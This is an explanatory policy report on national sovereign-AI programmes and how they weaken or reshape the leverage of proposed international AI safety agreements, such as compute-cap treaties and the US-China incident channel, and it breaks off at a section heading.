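# How national sovereign-AI strategies change the leverage of international AI safety agreements

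## What are sovereign AI and leverage?

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to build, run or control artificial intelligence under its own jurisdiction instead of depending on foreign providers. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments from Taiwan to Brazil have funded their own language models and supercomputers. Many of these models are adapted from ones that foreign companies published for anyone to download. Over the same years, diplomats and researchers have proposed international agreements on advanced AI safety to restrain the development of dangerous systems or keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

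An international AI safety agreement needs leverage, meaning some ability to change what a reluctant state does. A state that can run its own AI has less to lose if others cut off its access to the technology and less to gain if they offer it, so national programmes could remove much of this leverage. How much they remove depends on which parts of the technology the state still gets from others.

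### How developers train, adapt and run a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that training sets the weights in two stages. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. In pretraining, the model predicts missing text across a very large collection of documents, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, called the loss. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as science problems and programming, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever succeeded.

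All this takes computing power, or compute, which developers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The usual rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, publicly downloadable since 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI computing, gives the same figure and estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3 (2025).

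For several years, more training compute was the main visible sign of a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, grew about fivefold a year from 2020. Compute has since become a less reliable sign. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Training a frontier model therefore takes between 10²⁵ and several times 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lower part of that range produces far more capable models than it did in 2023.

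Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It takes much less compute than the original training because the new data is so much smaller. Running a billion tokens of, say, Thai legal text through Llama 3.1-405B would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the original run. Fine-tuning can teach a model a language or a speciality, or make it stop refusing certain requests. It has done less to improve a model's general capabilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that large general gains have usually required about ten times more training compute, so a developer seeking them would again have to build its own model. That observation predates the disclosures of 2026, and better algorithms may have weakened the link between training compute and capability.

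Inference means running the finished model to get answers. It takes about two operations per weight per token, so a thousand-token reply from a model of Llama's size takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a ten-billionth of a frontier training run. But models produce so many replies that developers use about four times as much compute on inference as on training, according to the same paper. Performance also rises when a model works on a problem for longer or tries many answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this can take nearly as much compute as a small training run. A state that holds a model's weights can therefore get better performance from the model just by using more compute.

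A model's weights are a file that can be copied without taking anything from the original holder, and a developer that has published them cannot recall the copies. At two bytes per number, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and does one job at a time, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute governable: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and its supply is concentrated. As an example of detectability, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. The paper also cautions that developers would be harder to detect if they learned to spread training over many scattered data centres.

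### What counts as sovereign

Definitions of sovereign AI differ mainly in how much a state has to own. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it as a policy of placing the development, deployment and control of models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. Chatham House, the British policy institute, requires only that a country be able to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. A country could meet that standard with foreign models. Chatham House also holds that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient, and that middle powers certainly cannot. Middle powers are states with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match those two in AI.

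AI sovereignty is a matter of degree. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats it as a continuum and observes that a state can seek control over training, inference, or both. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" for cases where a government controls some layers of the AI stack (energy, chips, data centres, data, models, applications and skilled people) and imports the rest.

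| What the state does | Example | What still comes from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a foreign model on servers at home | Packages of models and hardware that the Chinese company Zhipu AI markets to foreign governments | The model, its updates and the hardware |
| Fine-tunes a foreign model on national data | Taiwan's TAIDE, an adaptation of Meta's Llama | The base model and the Nvidia chips |
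| Trains from nothing on foreign hardware | The first version of Singapore's SEA-LION | Nvidia chips, rented through Amazon's cloud |
| Trains from nothing on domestic hardware | Japan's Fugaku-LLM, on processors by Fujitsu | Fabrication of those processors, in Taiwan |

Even the bottom row involves a foreign factory. Training from scratch indicates independence, but not how strong the model is. The largest of the first SEA-LION models, for example, had 7 billion weights and was trained on 980 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

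Programmes also move along the range, sometimes towards less independence. Singapore built its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then based the second version on Llama 3 and the third on Google's Gemma 2. According to Chavez, the Llama-based version generally beat other open models on Southeast Asian languages. A government that mostly wants a good model in its own languages therefore has a strong reason to build on an existing one. The number of governments that have done so matters a good deal for any agreement, because nobody can take back model weights that a government has already downloaded.

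### Three ways to move a state

Leverage over a state comes through denial, inducement or detection.

Denial means withholding something the state needs. In 2018 the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that relied on American chips. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and Washington lifted the ban only after the company paid a billion-dollar penalty. Inducement means offering something. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government proposes exporting a complete American package of chips, cloud services, models and applications, which CSET treats as a way to keep partners tied to American technology. Detection means finding out what a state is doing, so that others can expose a breach or respond to it. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment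 messages between banks, and used them to trace the financing of terrorism.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces denial and detection to a common source, the tendency of global networks to grow around a few hubs. Each new member gains most by joining the network that already has the most members, so the big hubs get bigger. SWIFT carried messages for about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted an efficient messaging service but unintentionally created a point of control for governments.

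Authority over a hub can let a state watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state can have one power without the other. The United States, for example, could collect huge amounts of foreign data from its internet companies but had no legal mechanism for ordering them to shut other countries out. In some markets, such as oil, neither effect is available because there are too many sellers for any single point to control the market.

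Edward Fishman, a scholar of sanctions, argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. Nvidia meets this test with more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. China also meets it by refining roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Farrell and Newman warn in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States now has to defend itself against other countries' chokepoints. Downloaded weights fail Fishman's test because thousands of people hold identical copies, so they are more like oil, which has many sellers, than like SWIFT.

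Using a chokepoint gives other states a reason to leave the network, and this part of the 2019 argument bears most directly on sovereign AI. States stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a cutoff changes that balance for every state that sees it. In Farrell and Newman's account, the ZTE ban appears to have led Beijing to seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chipmakers, and Western threats to exclude Russia from SWIFT led Moscow to look for other ways to pay. They expect the most damage if America's allies feel threatened, because allies are the most able to build credible alternatives. Many of today's sovereign AI programmes belong to allies.

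Singh and Sengupta's mathematical model gives the same result in a compact form. They have a government choose its openness *O*, from 0 (complete self-reliance) to 1 (fully networked). Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of *pO*. If *α* is the weight the government places on sovereignty and *λ* its sensitivity to risk, the best choice works out to

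*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*,

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. A foreign cutoff, even one aimed at somebody else, raises *p*, the perceived danger of depending on others, and the best level of openness falls. The parameters are matters of judgement, so the formula cannot predict how far a given government will retreat. It does make clear that the retreat can be partial. A government may replace its most exposed dependency and keep the others.

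Fear of a cutoff is only one of several motives. Chavez found that the goal governments state most often is protecting national languages and culture. The documents behind Fugaku-LLM do mention independence from foreign technology, and Australia's national science agency has raised the possibility that foreign models might become "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed". Programmes with cultural motives would probably exist even if no one had ever used a chokepoint, and restraint by the US or China would not end them.

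### Two aims of an agreement

An AI safety agreement may try to limit the training of more capable frontier models, or to limit the spread and misuse of existing capabilities. Recent proposals of the first kind have come from AI companies. For example, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a series of shared ceilings on models, defined partly by loss. Each laboratory would promise to stay below a ceiling until it had passed a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how its models behave. A treaty like this would mainly have to bind the few states that host frontier training.

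Limiting spread involves many more parties. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking and other cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Any government or criminal group with enough chips to run GLM-5.3 can use those skills. A ministry that fine-tunes such a model does not advance the frontier, so an agreement on frontier training could leave it out. An agreement on spread would have to cover what the ministry removes from the model, who gets access to it, and whether the ministry publishes the result.

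The two aims affect each other. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the frontier, halting frontier development would soon limit how capable downloadable models can get. Without a halt, anyone trying to contain a new dangerous capability would have about six months before it became publicly available.

Falling compute requirements make both harder. McCandlish said that a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (a line above which legal duties begin) could miss some quite capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) concludes more pessimistically that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may already be close to failing, because dangerous training could soon fit in clusters too small to monitor. A reply in the same thread noted that McCandlish was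 describing most models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a national programme with the same number of chips would not have Anthropic's methods. Even so, a state's distance from the frontier now depends on algorithms, which can leak as weights can, as well as on chips.

A point of control may serve one aim and be useless for the other, so the later sections test model-weight releases, chips, data centres, skilled people, and laws and standards against both aims.

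## Which international safety agreements exist, and which are proposed?

Governments have signed a series of international texts on AI since 2023, but no state has yet accepted an international limit on how capable a model may be or on who may publish one. These are the main texts by date:

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Political statement |
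| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan | Binding on states that ratify it, after the first five ratifications |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the US or UK | Political statement |
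| UN scientific panel and dialogue | August 2025 | All UN members | Advice and discussion |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Political statement |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | The two governments | Parallel official announcements |
| US-China understanding on military decisions | November 2026 | The two governments | Known from the US Treasury secretary's account |

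### One treaty and many promises

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England, where governments recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the danger together. Later summits moved away from that subject. The Paris statement dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI, and the New Delhi Declaration with wider access to the technology. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, perhaps because a promise to spread benefits restricts a government less than a promise of restraint.

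At Seoul, companies each promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Each company sets its own threshold and judges its own compliance, so an outsider would struggle to show that Z.ai broke any promise when it later published GLM-5.3, a model with hacking skills. Government programmes such as Singapore's SEA-LION and Taiwan's TAIDE never signed.

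Only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and states outside Europe may also join the convention. States that ratify it must ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a remedy when AI harms them, and report to a conference of the parties. These duties apply more directly to a ministry's own language model than to a private laboratory's, because each state may choose how it deals with private companies. Each state's own courts and regulators enforce the convention. States need not apply it to national security work, and it does not cover national defence. It has no rules on training compute, chips or published weights, so it could restrain how a government uses its national model but not how capable the model becomes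 or who else obtains a copy.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 independent scientists, who summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose binding obligations. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

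### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In the same week as that speech, the US government opened direct talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, in what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. When Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended a few days later, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

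The official American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for the name of the subject. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

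Neither text explains how the channel would work. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In a single interview, he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only "major" operations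 (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A system that picks individual targets by itself would violate the broad version but might satisfy the narrow one. Neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These steps help each government detect a little of what the other is doing, but only what the other chooses to report. The US is also still trying to deny China computing power. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres in other countries.

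### Proposals for binding rules

Some proposals would go further, starting with misuse. On 23 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The ban should be easy to agree on, since 189 states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Verification is hard because a government would have to show what its own and its citizens' copies of a model are doing.

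The most detailed proposal has the other aim, limiting the training of more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that building artificial superintelligence with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is much narrower than Trump's use of the term. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

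The treaty would work mainly through limits on training compute. Set against the systems described in the previous section, the limits look like this:

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any training up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B on a billion tokens (2.4 × 10²¹) |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report and approval | The largest of the first SEA-LION models (4 × 10²²) |
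| Training above 10²⁴ | Banned | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) |
| Further training, above 10²³, of a model older than the treaty | Banned | Running more than about 41 billion tokens through Llama 3.1-405B |

The proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the combined speed of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside declared and monitored sites. This cap supports the training limits, because a hidden cluster of that size could do little forbidden training. The team calculates that 16 H100s at realistic settings would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

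The ban's threshold is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They cite an estimate that this requirement has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, in about four years a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained today with 10²⁶. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods.

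The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and either state could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed on them, without a vote by the other parties. The Council could admit more members, and Scher and colleagues mention states with "specific leverage over AI development" as candidates.

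### Why everyone would have to join, and how

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must reach every country because the next developer would otherwise continue. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest actor would take longer to catch up, "likely in a couple of years". National programmes could shorten that second interval, since a government that starts from a strong open-weight model has much less work to do than one that starts from nothing. It is hard to say by how much, because the government would still need a large training run of its own.

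The team expects the two powers' influence to attract nearly all other states, and expects most governments to want the treaty once they understand the risks better. The draft includes inducements and threats for reluctant states. Sales of AI chips to members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, but the coalition could cut off both this and access to models over the internet. Economic sanctions would come next. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities where they had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression.

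Having both powers on the same side would add a lot to this leverage. A government that Washington turns away can currently get models, and to a smaller extent chips, from Chinese suppliers. Under the draft, American and Chinese suppliers would impose the same conditions.

Still, the team expects other countries to follow without examining any in particular, and following would require China to act against its own diplomacy. In July 2026 Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. If China signed the draft, it would be denying chips to any of those 29 countries that stayed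 out.

The draft also lets reluctant states commit gradually. Its first two stages consist of declarations, communication channels and voluntary disclosures, and limits begin only in the third. The steps that Washington and Beijing took in autumn 2026 resemble parts of the first two, but neither has committed to giving advance notice of large training runs or exchanging data-centre locations each year, both of which the second stage would involve.

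### Models that are already out

The draft is lenient towards models that predate it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of the weights. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models but feasible to prevent major changes to them. They therefore count any training of an older model as "post-training" and cap it at 10²³ FLOP. As worded, the cap applies to each run, so a developer might try to get around it by splitting the training into several runs.

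The treaty's rules would barely affect a government that adapts an open-weight model. It could fine-tune Llama 3.1-405B on about four billion tokens of its own text before it had to report anything. It could then run the model on sixteen H100s, a cluster small enough that the treaty leaves it unmonitored. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights need about 800. Serving a whole country would take many more chips, which would have to be in declared sites, but the government could still use them.

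This leniency rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their everyday use to help much in creating superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also need far more intrusive controls on inference. Misuse has since become a more pressing problem, and Bessent complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks. The treaty would not remove such models from circulation, but it would stop developers from publishing much stronger ones, so the capability available to everyone would depend heavily on when it took effect.

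### When a capable state stays outside

Scher and colleagues try to design an agreement that leaves no state outside it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, considers a case in which some states stay out. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign a cap on training compute, while a few other states keep a much smaller but not negligible ability to develop frontier AI. Under this assumption, the non-signatories would include Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states. Signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Finke thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, and uses the pessimistic case to check that the agreement could survive it.

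In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Once the data centre opened, the outsider would be roughly level with the leading signatories, because the cap had kept them from advancing. The signatories therefore need to be able to withdraw in no more time than construction takes. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, and the fastest completed frontier site took about four. Finke therefore recommends that a signatory be free to leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten had longer notice periods.

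The warning time depends on how high the cap is. Finke assumes a limit that takes a large modern data centre to reach. Under the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in 12 days and 100 would reach it in about four months, so a country outside the treaty with a modest national cluster would not need to build anything new. It would still be behind the leaders at that point, because they would have the stronger models they trained before the treaty. But it could keep going past the limit, and the warning time would be much shorter than the time it takes to build a gigawatt site.

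Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Each capable state that stays out therefore weakens the members' promises to one another. The United States, for example, cited outside threats when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Leaving out the clause might not hold members either, because the law of treaties lets a party withdraw after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. Finke considers an outsider with a real chance of overtaking the signatories a likely example.

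Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. After leaving, the state could still face sabotage or attack if it worked towards superintelligence. These terms protect members from a defector, but they could also deter governments that doubt they will want to stay. Finke gives that problem more weight and proposes an initial five-year term, in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

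### What middle powers would have to do

The summit declarations and the UN bodies need only signatures and attendance from middle powers, and they lose little if one country stays away. The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and then needs states that are willing to apply its rules to their own AI systems.

The US-China channel requires nothing of other countries. Bessent spoke of each side warning the other about its own models. If a third government fine-tunes a Chinese model and runs it domestically on American chips, it is unclear whether the US or China would know about an accident, or which of them would report it. To cover that case, the third government would have to report the accident itself.

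A ban on misuse would require more of these governments, because each would have to control its own adapted models. Any one government could make the ban ineffective everywhere by publishing a single version without safeguards.

A cap on training would most need the cooperation of middle powers that control parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. If either government refused to cooperate, the coalition could not reliably deny chips to outsiders. Taiwan's disputed status makes formal membership awkward, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty.

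Countries that only buy chips would have to register their clusters, admit inspectors and refuse to host developers who wanted to escape the limits. For a project the size of the first SEA-LION, the government would also have to disclose all the training code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. In return, the draft's second stage would provide shared computing resources, which are meant to make "fully independent programs" unnecessary. That might satisfy a government that mainly wants a good model in its own languages, since most fine-tuning would stay unrestricted. It would be less likely to satisfy a government that started its programme for fear of a foreign cutoff, because the treaty would let the United States and China order one.

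## What are governments building, and on whose models?

What an agreement can require of a middle power depends on what its government has already built and who supplied the parts. The fullest count of government-backed AI projects comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, where Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon track them everywhere except the United States and China. They describe their method in the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026).

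### How CNAS counts

To be included in the index, a project needs a formal government commitment, such as a contract or a law, and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time. It must explicitly serve national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture. It also needs at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Where a government keeps the budget secret, the researchers judge the scale from the hardware or model size. They exclude partnerships that exist only in press releases, ordinary purchases of commercial AI services, and regulation without investment.

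The floors are low so that poorer countries' projects count, and the index includes projects that governments have announced but not begun. It is therefore a better guide to how many governments want AI of their own than to how much they have. Four entries from CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's public page, give an idea of the range:

| Project | Budget | Chips | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
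| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | $3.54 billion | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Operating |
| 1HealthAI, Spain | $97.1 million | Not specified | In development |
| Adastra2, France | $26.5 million | 112 AMD MI300A | Operating |
| African Compute Initiative, South Africa | $4.2 million | Not disclosed | In development |

An MI300A is about as fast as an H100, so even Adastra2 has around seven times the computing power that the Scher draft treaty would let anyone keep outside declared sites.

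CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index grew from 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in January 2026 to 184 in 67 countries and the European Union by June. Governments launched more projects in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2024, and four-fifths of the new ones were infrastructure, such as data centres. The ten countries that joined the list for the first time, including Ghana, Nepal and Pakistan, are all low- or middle-income.

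Investment is spread much less evenly than projects. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix money already spent with money governments have only promised, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. Two in five countries in the index back only one project each.

### Whose weights they start from

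*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay in Chavez's newsletter Consensus Drift, examines the 50 language-model projects in the January count. Forty of them disclose how their developers made the model: 17 trained one from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. The 23 projects that adapted existing models named 36 bases in total, since several used more than one. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the 36, with Meta's Llama accounting for 14, Google's Gemma for 6 and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for 3. The French company Mistral's models account for 7 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5.

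The mix of base models was changing during 2025. No government announced a new model based on Mistral's after Poland's PLLuM in February. Qwen had appeared in only one project before 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION, and then gained one a quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the UAE. Chavez estimates that at this pace Chinese models could be the base for roughly a quarter of new national model projects by the end of 2027. Four projects are weak evidence of a trend, but the June data are consistent with it. By then Egypt was also using Qwen, and Kazakhstan had built AlemLLM with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI. Llama's total was still 14 projects, so few if any new ones had chosen it.

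Other users moved to Chinese models sooner. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 15.8 percent for American models, according to the Brookings Institution report *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

CNAS counted 21 from-scratch projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. The number may not have risen during 2026, because the January count was already 17, or 21 with the four hybrids. CNAS put from-scratch models at about 40 percent of all model projects, but 21 out of roughly 63 is a third. All the from-scratch models are well behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

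Most of these governments also release their models' weights or have promised to. This is true of 43 of the 50 projects in the January count (86 percent). Of those, 26 release weights under permissive licences, 11 attach conditions such as a ban on commercial use, and 6 have promised a release. Only three projects are clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA, Oman's Moein and a Vietnamese pilot for public administration. An agreement to prevent misuse would therefore have to cover national programmes as publishers of models as well as users. Their present models add little danger, because stronger ones are already available for download. That would change if a government caught up with the best open models and kept the same release policy.

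### The UAE: from borrowing a model to supplying one

The UAE's flagship AI model is built on a Chinese one, and its planned flagship data centre relies on American companies. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the state-aligned company G42 released K2 Think, a model with 32 billion weights. *K2-Think* (2025) describes how the developers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, trained it further on long chains of reasoning, and gave it extra inference compute for each answer. On mathematics it matched or beat much larger models. The release came a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a planned data-centre campus of several gigawatts that depends on American companies for its chips, models and operation.

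The university's Institute of Foundation Models then trained its own base model, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes as "built from scratch" and close in performance to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. In January 2026 the institute rebuilt K2 Think on this base, with 70 billion weights, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the new version "100% sovereign". The training data included science questions from Nemotron, a dataset published by Nvidia, so "sovereign" meant that the institute had chosen the data and produced the weights, not that everything in the model was Emirati.

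In September 2026 the institute published K2 Horizon, six models with up to 375 billion weights. Its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release included the training data and code, so that researchers could reproduce the models (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the data was still missing a day later. The developers acknowledge in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that three of the models copy the number of layers, the width and the attention settings of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These design choices are already public, so Alibaba cannot withdraw them.

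By November other Emirati projects were building on K2 Horizon. The new version of Jais, the UAE's Arabic model, started from K2 Horizon's finished weights, and further training raised the average Arabic score by 9 to 35 points, depending on model size (*Jais 3*, 2026). In fourteen months the UAE had gone from adapting a Chinese model to supplying one that anyone can adapt under a licence that allows almost any use.

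The UAE still relies on American companies for chips and cloud operations. Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud on Nvidia chips. Under a 2024 deal, G42 owns the physical infrastructure while Microsoft runs it and handles compliance. An assurance agreement between governments covers the arrangement. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the UAE thereby cedes many governance and security decisions to an American company. Washington retains considerable influence over the machines the UAE uses to run its models, but little over which model it chooses.

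### South Korea: from nothing, on bought chips

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams to build national models from scratch. One of them, led by the phone company SK Telecom, finished A.X K1 in December. The government paid part of the cost through grants of undisclosed size, and SK Telecom bought the chips itself, starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200s and ending with 1,536. The team includes a Korean chip designer, Rebellions, but it trained the model on Nvidia hardware, which took about 73 days. SK Telecom has published the weights for anyone to use, modify or sell.

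A.X K1 has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion for any one token. This design, called mixture-of-experts, greatly reduces the compute needed to train a large model. Training on about 10 trillion tokens of text took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated at six operations per active weight per token. That is a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and twice the level above which the Scher draft would ban training. The draft would have stopped the Korean project but allowed Taiwan's adaptation of Llama, so if the ban applied today, it would affect the governments that had tried hardest to avoid foreign models.

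### Smaller and looser programmes

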